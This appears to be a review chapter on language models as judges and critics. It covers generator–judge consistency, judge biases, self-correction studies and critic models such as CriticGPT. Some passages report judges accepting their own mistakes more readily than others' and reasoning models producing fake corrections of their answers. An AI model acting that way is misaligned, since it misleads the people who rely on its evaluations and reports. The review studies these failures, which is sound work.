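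In the *interrogative* test, the model answers questions about text it has just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three people spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues did not test people on their own writing, but assumed they would be nearly perfect.

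These results compare models with people, so they don't show that models generate better than they judge, although they are sometimes read that way. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% at writing answers and 85% at picking them, while people score 75% and 95%. The model is better at picking than at writing, but the paradox still holds because people's scores rise more between the two tasks. Raw scores on the two tasks also aren't directly comparable.

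The results show that writing good answers is poor evidence that a model can recognise them, at least for the models of 2023. Whether this shows a lack of understanding depends on whether one defines understanding by the two tests. West and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that, but they did not test this explanation.

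*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) also found a gap between writing and judging in newer models. Twelve models wrote elaborate analogies and graded one another's for factual accuracy, and the strongest writers were middling judges. However, the study rated each judge by its agreement with the others, so a judge that spotted an error the rest had missed would have lost credit for it.

### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

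Li and colleagues looked only at answers the generator actually gave, while Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found contradictions among the answers it might have given. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, but its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit". It answers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

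They therefore gave every candidate answer two scores. The generator's score is the log-odds of the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment. The judge's score is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" when the model is asked whether the answer is right. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores over all candidates, scaled so that 100 is perfect. Gemma-2-2B scored 76 on category questions like the one about poodles, and 58 on questions about whether one word can replace another in a sentence.

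RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two candidates to which the generator gives clearly different probabilities, and trains the judge to put them in the same order. If w is the candidate the generator favours and l is the other, training minimises

−log σ(β[log p(Yes | w) − log p(Yes | l)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss is small when the judge's "Yes" is much more likely for w than for l. Across models and tasks this raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average. On category questions it rose from 76 to 94, with only a small loss in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

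Other tasks fared worse. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemma's correlation rose from 19 to 57, but the share of right answers that the judge accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The generator suffered as well. On a scale where 100 means that the right answer always ranks first and 50 that it always ranks second, it fell from 53 to 10. The two roles agreed more and knew less. (Two other small models kept most of their accuracy as generators.)

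Another problem with requiring a model's scores as a generator and as a judge to match is that a sensible model would fail the test. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to the same question, and a good judge should accept both, but a good generator will nearly always use the more common phrase. Likewise, a model asked for a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are correct.

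Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the generator for a *wrong* answer. They imagine a rational agent that is unsure which answers are right, but never gives one it believes to be wrong when it wants a right one, or the reverse. For such an agent they prove that

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

Here p_V is the judge's probability that the answer is right, p_G is the probability of giving that answer when asked for a right one, and p_G′ is the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. The remaining factor, r, is how likely the agent is to use the phrase when it believes the answer is wrong, relative to when it believes the answer is right. If the agent is equally likely to use the phrase in both cases, r is about 1 and can be left out.

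For example, "heart attack" might have a probability of 0.5 as a right answer and 0.01 as a deliberately wrong one, and "myocardial infarction" 0.05 and 0.001. The first phrase is ten times as likely in each case, but both ratios are 50, so the judge should be equally confident in both. Real models aren't rational agents of this kind, and r is hard to measure, so the corrected score, log p_G − log p_G′, is an approximation. A version that is easier to compute replaces p_G′ with the probability of the phrase when no question is given.

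Correcting the generator's scores removed part of the apparent inconsistency before any training. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "include at least ten placeholders", the version of the correction that needs less computation raised the correlation for a larger Gemma model from 16 to 44. It also raised the chance that the generator's score ranked a right answer above a wrong one from 57.5% to 81%. But on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, the same version lowered the correlation from 34 to 22, while the version using deliberately wrong answers raised it to 38.5.

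Their training method, FLORA, reverses the direction of RankAlign and teaches the generator to rank answers as the judge does. This makes sense on the tasks they chose, where the judge was better than the generator. FLORA also trains on some answers already labelled right or wrong, so unlike Li and colleagues' method, it needs an answer key. On HumanEval, the correlation for Gemma-4-31B reached 76, compared with 49 for the best earlier method, and the judge's accuracy did not fall in any of the settings tested. For Qwen-3.5-9B, however, ordinary training on the labelled answers produced a better code generator than FLORA did, at least by this measure.

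All of these scores measure how well the generator ranks a fixed list of answers. The experiments do not show that the first answer a user would see improves, which is what matters most if the aim is to use good judging to generate better answers.

### Have newer models become consistent?

Models trained to reason at length contradict themselves much less on some tests. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then classified what they had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But o3-mini scored 0.66 on a second test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them rightly or slightly wrongly on request, and graded the answers. That score means that about a third of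 its grades didn't match the kind of answer it had been asked to write.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. The models' average agreement with themselves, corrected for chance, was 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept. It was −0.08 when they were asked to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise that the reasoning was incomplete.

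The second result is hard to interpret, because the generator's supposedly incomplete reasoning may have been complete. The researchers' own example of incomplete reasoning is that 11 is the prime among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it's the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That reasoning is sufficient, since every composite number up to 11 has 2 or 3 as a factor, so a judge that called it complete would be right. The researchers mistakenly say that one would also have to rule out 5.

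A more serious problem is that in ten of the twelve tests the consistent verdict is always "yes", even when the question is whether an answer is wrong. A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on all ten, a flaw that Li and colleagues had removed by randomising. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. This makes it hard to interpret GPT-4o's perfect 1.00 at recognising its own right answers with wrong reasoning, or the newer GPT-5's score of −0.05.

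It also complicates their main finding, that more consistent models make *more* mistakes. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. After adjustment for medical knowledge, a model whose consistency was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating an error. This pattern appears only in comparisons between models, since each model was no more error-prone on the concepts it applied most consistently. The comparison covered only about ten models, so some other difference between them, such as a readiness to say yes, could explain the pattern.

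*Verification Mirage* (2026) has better evidence that a model can agree with its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each mistake was, the analysis found that all six accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

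Asking the same question in different ways doesn't reliably expose such errors either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) varied the wording, language and order of options, among other things, and measured how often answers were consistent but incorrect. For GPT-5.5, the rate was between 3.5% and 9.7%, depending on what was varied. When the options were reordered, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 136 such cases between them, and in all of them the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

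## What makes a language model a reliable judge

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to show it one answer and ask whether the answer is right, or how good it is on a scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) uses a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its view briefly, and finish with a whole number from 1 to 10. Alternatively, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A researcher can also supply a rubric, a written list of criteria, and collect a verdict on each one. In any of these formats, the judge may decide with or without reasoning first, and with or without a reference answer to compare with.

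A model judging without a reference answer may have to work one out itself. If it has no other way to judge, it can't usefully check answers to questions it couldn't answer.

### Must a judge be able to solve the problem?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 100 questions from each of 21 sets, which covered school arithmetic, exam questions in 14 subjects, and open-ended conversation and writing. The eleven models also judged three weaker models' answers to the same questions, reasoning about each answer separately and marking it correct or incorrect. For every question, the researchers therefore knew whether a model could answer it and whether that model's verdict on another model's answer was right.

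The models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, but that might only show that some models are better at everything. Testing whether a judge uses what it knows about a particular question requires comparing a single model's verdicts on questions it answered correctly with its verdicts on the rest, because its general ability is then the same in both groups. The difference looked very large at first. On the exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an F1 score of 89% as a judge where it had answered correctly and 33% where it hadn't. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

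Much of that difference may be an artefact. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so the weaker models had probably answered most of them correctly too. If a share p of the answers is right, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 89% when 80% of the answers are right and 33% when 20% are, so a judge with no knowledge could produce the same two scores. The real judges did accept too many answers. The share they marked correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on the exam questions, 23 to 36 in writing and only 1 to 7 in arithmetic.

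Lin and colleagues therefore held the correctness of the judged answer fixed. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was right. The partial correlation between G and J is

r(G,J|A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset they report, and never reached 0.5. They conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to generate.

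I think that goes too far, because a low correlation can hide a large effect.

Suppose that a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and judges one answer to each. The answers are right for 60 of the 80 questions it can solve and 5 of the 20 it can't. The model accepts 97% of right answers in both groups, but it rejects 60% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and only 20% of wrong answers to the rest. The partial correlation in this example is only 0.29, even though the model is three times as likely to catch a mistake when it can solve the question.

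Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, avoided the tendency to answer "correct" by using pairs. Twelve judges each chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, so guessing would score 50%. Again the better solvers were the better judges, but the judges chose wrongly on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve. In one problem, (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x). A small Qwen model solved it correctly, giving (8, 2), but when judging, it praised an answer of (2, 2) and marked (8, 2) as a mistake.

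The published figures also make it possible to work out how well the judges did on problems they could *not* solve, which the fourth column of this table gives for two of them, in percent:

| Judge and subject | Solved | Judged correctly, if solved | Judged correctly, if not solved | Judged correctly, given the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 53 | 66 | 57 | 78 |
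| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66 | 66 | 68 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate science | 32 | 56 | 49 | 75 |
| R1-Distill-32B, exam questions | 82 | 83 | 60 | 94 |
| R1-Distill-32B, mathematics | 91 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| R1-Distill-32B, graduate science | 72 | 76 | 42 | 93 |

On exam and science questions, both models judged better when they had solved the problem. In mathematics, solving the problem made almost no difference, as expected from the search argument. The larger model failed on only about 45 mathematics problems, so its 94% is approximate. The 42% for science is below chance. A model with a mistaken belief about chemistry tends to prefer the answer that contains the same mistake.

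The last column shows that knowing the answer is nearly enough for a judge to reach a good verdict. Sun and colleagues infer from the column that a model's ability to solve problems limits how well it can judge answers. That inference assumes that a judge needs to know the answer, which the column doesn't show and the mathematics rows suggest is false.

Both studies then made judges rely on their own solutions. Lin and colleagues gave each judge its earlier answer as the reference, which raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. Part of that increase is built into the method, because a judge that only compares an answer with its own will be right whenever its own is. On the exam questions, the method improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. Sun and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to write a solution before judging, with half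 the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. Of the problems it solved, the share it misjudged fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered that share to 30%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to nearly 45%.

Both designs show that stronger solvers are better judges on average, that a model can solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it, and that models often fail to use what they know when they judge. Skill in the subject also seems to matter, beyond general strength. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which are judges that output only a number. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known for being good at mathematics, judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

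A judge can also help a much stronger generator. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at command-line tasks. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the attempt Gemini chose succeeded 86.5% of the time. A perfect judge, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one, would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved 38% of the possible improvement. Gemini could read the output and error messages of every command, which may show whether a task succeeded even to a reader who couldn't have done it.

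Conversely, strong generators sometimes make mediocre judges. *RankJudge* (2026) rated 21 judges of multi-turn conversations on a chess-style scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, and GPT-5.5 scored 1867. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1510, well below the 1695 scored by Gemma-4-31B, a far cheaper open model.

### Ties, criteria and tools

Scoring answers one at a time often produces ties. Lail and Markham had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question, only one of which was good. The model gave tied scores on 20.4% of the questions, and the researchers counted every tie as an error. When they averaged eight scores for each answer, ties fell to 4.5% and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. In many of the original errors, therefore, the judge had expressed no preference rather than preferring a bad answer.

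Kwok and colleagues get a finer score from a single reading by using the probabilities behind it. If a judge gives probability 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the usual method reports 4. Theirs reports the expected score,

R = Σ p(v) × v

summed over the possible scores v, which here is 4.4. Another answer might also get a 4 by the usual method but have an expected score of 4.1, and the two would no longer tie.

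One test compared two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which had properly checked that the new query gave the same results as the old one. Over 100 repetitions on a five-point scale, the usual method ranked the better attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. The expected score ranked it higher 69 times and lower 31 times, and a 20-point scale improved this to 77 and 23. Breaking the ties at random would have made the usual method right about 56 times, so the gain is real but smaller than the raw counts suggest. Across many command-line tasks, the finer scale raised accuracy in comparing pairs of attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%.

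Splitting a judgment into criteria also helped. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed signs of failure. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75% to 76%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. Lail and Markham tried something simpler, a single added sentence such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical steps are valid. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 73%, but lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 75% to 68%. With only 183 mathematics questions, each figure could be off by six or seven points, so neither change says much about how another judge would respond. (Checking long answers against detailed rubrics raises further problems, which belong with creative writing and research reports.)

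Writing more or using tools doesn't reliably improve a judge's verdicts. In *RankJudge*, many mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per comparison, while the top-ranked judge wrote about 1,700. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked judges whether an AI agent had completed a long computer task, and let some of them inspect the record with software tools instead of reading it in the prompt. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%.

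### Biases

A judge may be able to identify the right answer and still be swayed by something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures several such weaknesses on the same material. Starting from questions with known answers, GPT-4o expanded each right answer into a few sentences and wrote a rival with one planted error. The error could be an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges then compared the pairs under varying conditions.

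A language model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 139 especially subtle pairs in both orders, 76.3% of its verdicts were right, but it was right in both orders on only 71.2% of pairs. Its verdict was therefore right in one order and wrong in the other on about 10% of pairs, compared with about 25% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer judges still have some of this weakness. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the accurate answer from four candidates 86.0% of the time. Pooling its verdicts over seven orderings raised this to 91.3%, although some of that gain may come from asking more often.

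The researchers padded the wrong answer in each pair with harmless filler until it was about twice as long. Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain and padded versions correctly on 32% of pairs. When the researchers rewrote the answers in a more polished style, it judged both versions correctly on 74%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% in both tests, so padding is a serious problem for only some judges. These figures come from 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, so all the weaknesses look larger than they would on ordinary material.

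*Preference for its own text.* Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had an advantage in judging text it had written, and it ranked sixth of seven judges. But GPT-4o had written both answers in every pair, so a preference for its own text couldn't have favoured either one. *Verification Mirage* provides better evidence from a test on medical images. Its judges assessed other models' mistakes as well as their own, and their odds of accepting a mistake were at least twice as high when it was their own.

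The planted errors also showed that judges have trouble noticing omissions. When the worse answer left out a necessary qualification, Sonnet 4.5 chose the better one in only 37% of the subtle pairs, compared with 81% when the error was an invented fact. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, two of the three weakest judges overall, did best on omissions, with 57% and 52%. There were only 30 pairs of this kind, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the seven judges was clearly better than chance. Noticing an omission is closer to generating than checking a stated claim is, because the judge has to supply the missing point itself.

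Biases can also matter much more when somebody tries to exploit them. JudgeBench-Pro is a harder version of the JudgeBench benchmark, with misleading features added to the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's average score across knowledge questions, reasoning questions and agreement across both answer orders was 47 points lower than on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was 11 points lower, though its score on reasoning questions did not fall.

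*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence two Qwen3 judges expressed was only weakly related to whether their verdicts were right. The judges' internal activity was a better guide. Among cases with the same verdict, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activity for right verdicts and the average for wrong ones. They then measured how closely the activity behind a new verdict pointed in the direction of this difference.

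### The same judges in several subjects

If judging were easiest where answers are easiest to check mechanically, judges should do best in mathematics and worst on questions of value. RewardBench 2 gives nearly the reverse. Its main categories offer one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. These are recent results by category, in percent:

| Judge | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic | Factual accuracy | Safety |
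|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 34 | 61 | 70 | 76 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores and a criterion | 49 | 79 | 83 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one score | 38 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight scores | 53 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and a criterion | 68 | 90 | 82 | 86 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 90 | 81 | 76 | 88 |

The last row comes from Malik and colleagues and the others from Lail and Markham. Safety scores are higher than mathematics scores in 14 of the 15 conditions that Lail and Markham's main results break down by category, and for 20 of the 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list. The two exceptions, Sonnet 4.6 with eight scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score higher in mathematics by less than two points. Lail and Markham switched off extended reasoning, which probably lowered their judges' scores more in mathematics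 than in safety.

Language models score lowest when judging whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Programs supplied the reference verdicts. A short program can check that rule perfectly, but language models do badly at it, perhaps because they process text in fragments of words rather than letters.

The high safety scores are probably due in large part to how Malik and colleagues chose the wrong answers. Each safety question pairs one response that declines a request with three that comply, so a judge that always picked the refusal would score 100% without assessing whether anything was dangerous. Lail and Markham also added a criterion that directs the judge to look for appropriate refusals. In mathematics, the wrong answers are models' own failed attempts, which look like the right answer, so the judge has to find an error in the working or solve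 the problem. For factual questions, the researchers told models to insert subtle errors into some of the answers and accepted a label only if two other models agreed on it, so these labels are less reliable than the ones in mathematics.

Results on the original RewardBench support this explanation. Sun and colleagues tested eight small judges on it, and seven scored higher on reasoning (mathematics and code) than on safety. One of the seven scored 96% on reasoning and 88% on safety. Small reward models show the opposite pattern on RewardBench 2, where they score above 90% on safety and between about 60% and 80% on mathematics, so the scores seem to depend more on the questions than on the judges. Unlike other judges, safety judges can also change their verdicts when a safety instruction is reworded.

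*JudgeBench* (2024) avoids some of these difficulties. It has 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. When the benchmark appeared, strong judges often did only slightly better than guessing, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Li, Liu and colleagues give newer scores for two of the subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 85% of knowledge questions and 94% of reasoning questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% and 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on knowledge (79%) than on reasoning (75%), as did Llama-3.3-70B (62% and 55%). Which subject is easier therefore depends on the judge, even when the questions are the same and the answer keys are reliable.

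Scores for the newest models are scarce. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 75% for GPT-6 on 100 RewardBench 2 questions, twenty from each of the five categories in the table. This score is a poor basis for comparison with GPT-5.4 because the sample is small and GPT-6 was given all four answers together in one fixed order.

These figures all measure accuracy on prepared answers rather than a generation-verification gap, but they predict the gap fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a small generator, on tasks in mathematics, code, facts and following instructions. A judge's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. The scores were much less informative when the researchers used 17 of the judges to train the generator. Every reasonably good judge produced about the same improvement, except that judges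 built on a different base model from the generator's often failed to help, even when their scores were among the highest.

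## Whether models can say what is wrong

A reward model outputs only a number, so it can rank one answer below another without giving a reason. That may be enough for picking the best of several answers, but it is less useful to a person supervising a model whose answers they cannot assess unaided, because they have to take the score on trust. A specific criticism gives them something to check. For example, a host who is told that the romesco in a dinner plan contains almonds can look at the ingredients.

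A judge can sometimes do better than chance without being able to say what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a judge of summaries might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often had flaws in its training data, and so mark a summary down without finding a flaw in it. A critic can also find flaws that a judge misses. Suppose that no programmer knows about some common security hole. A judge trained on programmers' verdicts will learn to accept code with the hole, because the programmers accepted it. A critic might still point the hole out, and the programmers could then confirm it.

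### A critic of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to imitate people at six tasks: writing answers, judging whether an answer had a flaw, writing critiques, judging whether a critique was valid and helpful, rewriting an answer using a critique, and rewriting an answer without one. Because one model did all six, what it learned from writing and judging answers could in principle help it write critiques. The main results concern summaries of one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary sets the story of a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game (Minecraft).

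To test whether such critiques help people, the researchers asked readers to list the flaws in summaries of longer passages, and gave some readers eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Readers found the planted flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

The writers of the misleading summaries checked the readers' lists of criticisms, because readers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't. The help therefore let readers find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy, although they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

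The critiques also changed how people rated ordinary summaries by the model. Unaided readers reported a flaw in 54% of the summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they reported a flaw in 78% and rated them 4.9. Many of the extra flaws were minor, but the difference suggests that unaided human judgments, a common reference for scoring judges, are too lenient.

### The discriminator-critique gap

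Saunders and colleagues compared judging with criticising by using each to choose between two answers from the same generator. The judge chooses the answer to which it assigns the lower probability of a flaw. The critic writes one critique of each answer, and a person rates whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The answer with the less severe flaw counts as the critic's choice, and invalid critiques are given the lowest severity.

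The *discriminator-critique gap* is the quality of the judge's choices minus the quality of the critic's. For example, if the judge's choices beat an ordinary answer 60% of the time and the critic's do so 56% of the time, the gap is 4 percentage points. A positive gap means the model is better at detecting bad answers than at showing people what is wrong with them.

The researchers measured the gap on summaries and on artificial tasks for which a program could check both answers and critiques:

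| Task | What the critique must contain | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a passage | Any flaw, in words | Positive |
| 3-SAT (making every clause of a logical formula true) | A clause that is still false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage) | A wrong answer and the correct option | Negative |

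A negative gap arises because a person or program discards every false critique, so wrong guesses don't count against the critic, while nobody corrects the judge's mistakes. Without this help, the gap would be odd, since a model that can name the flaw in an answer should also be able to tell that the answer is flawed.

For example, suppose that one of two answers is right, and that the critic finds the error in a wrong answer only half the time. Its critique of the right answer is always false, so the checker discards it. The right answer therefore wins outright half the time and wins by coin toss another quarter of the time, for a total of 75%. A judge that gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict, and is right on 70% of them, would choose the right answer only 70% of the time. Guessing is especially easy on RACE, where two questions with three other options each allow only six possible critiques,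 so even a random one exposes a mistake at least one time in six.

Whether this help counts as cheating depends on the purpose. If a person will check each critique, the help is a real advantage of working with a critic. To test the model without this help, the researchers had it rate its own critiques and used the ratings to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques to choose from, but levelled off below the judge's accuracy.

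For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Because one critique per answer is little to go on, the researchers also let people check eight. The choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the judge's. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE it widened.

The sign of the gap doesn't simply depend on whether the task is mathematics or writing, since 3-SAT and addition have gaps of opposite sign even though a program can check answers to both. These models all date from 2022 and learned only by imitation, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current models.

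### Correcting one's own answers

If a model can find the flaws in its own answers, it might be able to fix them without human help. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, the larger models improved their summaries this way. But using a critique worked better than rewriting without one only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the one the judge ranked highest may have worked better still, so it is unclear how much the critiques helped.

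Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on questions with known answers. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in front of it, for up to two rounds. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds | Stopping once right |
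|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, school arithmetic | 62.0 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0 | 36.5 | – |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Earlier studies had done the same and reported large gains, but some of those gains required no skill. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would fix half of its mistakes within two guesses. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

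Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, but a fairly good judge could produce the same result. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p)f − pb

Revision breaks even when f/b, the rate of fixing wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones, equals p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. For GPT-4 on arithmetic, that ratio is 95.5/4.5, or about 21. If the model fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, its accuracy would fall from 95.5% to about 92%. The break-even point is much easier to reach when filtering by a judge's verdicts, because it doesn't rise with the generator's accuracy.

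The wording of the request also matters, since asking a model to look for problems may push it to change its answer. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on arithmetic problems, and none improved the scores. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%, depending on the wording, while Llama-2 scored between 30.5% and 41.5%. They also found that self-correction can appear to help when the initial instructions are poor. On a writing task with set constraints, an earlier self-correction method raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Stating the requirements fully in the first request gave 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

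A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, and in the other, the claim appears as the beginning of the model's own reply. The *blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

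On average, 14 open models not trained for long reasoning recovered from an error in their own text 64.5% less often than from the same error in the user's text.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time, and 79.3% of the time when "Wait" was added. With the reasoning mode on, it reached 89.4%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Typical training conversations contain almost no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

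Planted errors probably exaggerate the effect, because the model would often not make them itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest as errors.

Models trained to reason at length have little or no blind spot on this test, but they may still be poor at revising a finished answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) tested eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the reasoning after a model's first answer mostly confirmed that answer and seldom overturned it. Confirming a right answer is not a failure, and a model may have fixed mistakes before reaching its first answer. But *FoE* (2026) reports that self-reflection corrected very few of the remaining errors. In the later solutions within a model's reasoning, fake corrections and refusals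 to correct were more common than real corrections.

Results outside mathematics are similar. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), prompting models to review their reasoning brought modest gains on one set of medical questions and little or no benefit on two others, and extra rounds didn't reliably help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares how models and people revise their own answers. On questions with objective answers, models revising an answer were in effect answering again from scratch, and their results didn't improve overall. Revision failed at different steps depending on the task and the model, so better error detection alone would not always fix the problem.

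### CriticGPT and invented flaws

OpenAI returned to critics that assist people, this time for code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to quote parts of an answer and comment on what is wrong with them. In one example, a program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checks only whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get past the check with another folder whose name begins the same way.

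Training a critic is hard when nobody knows what the right criticism is. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, perhaps because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

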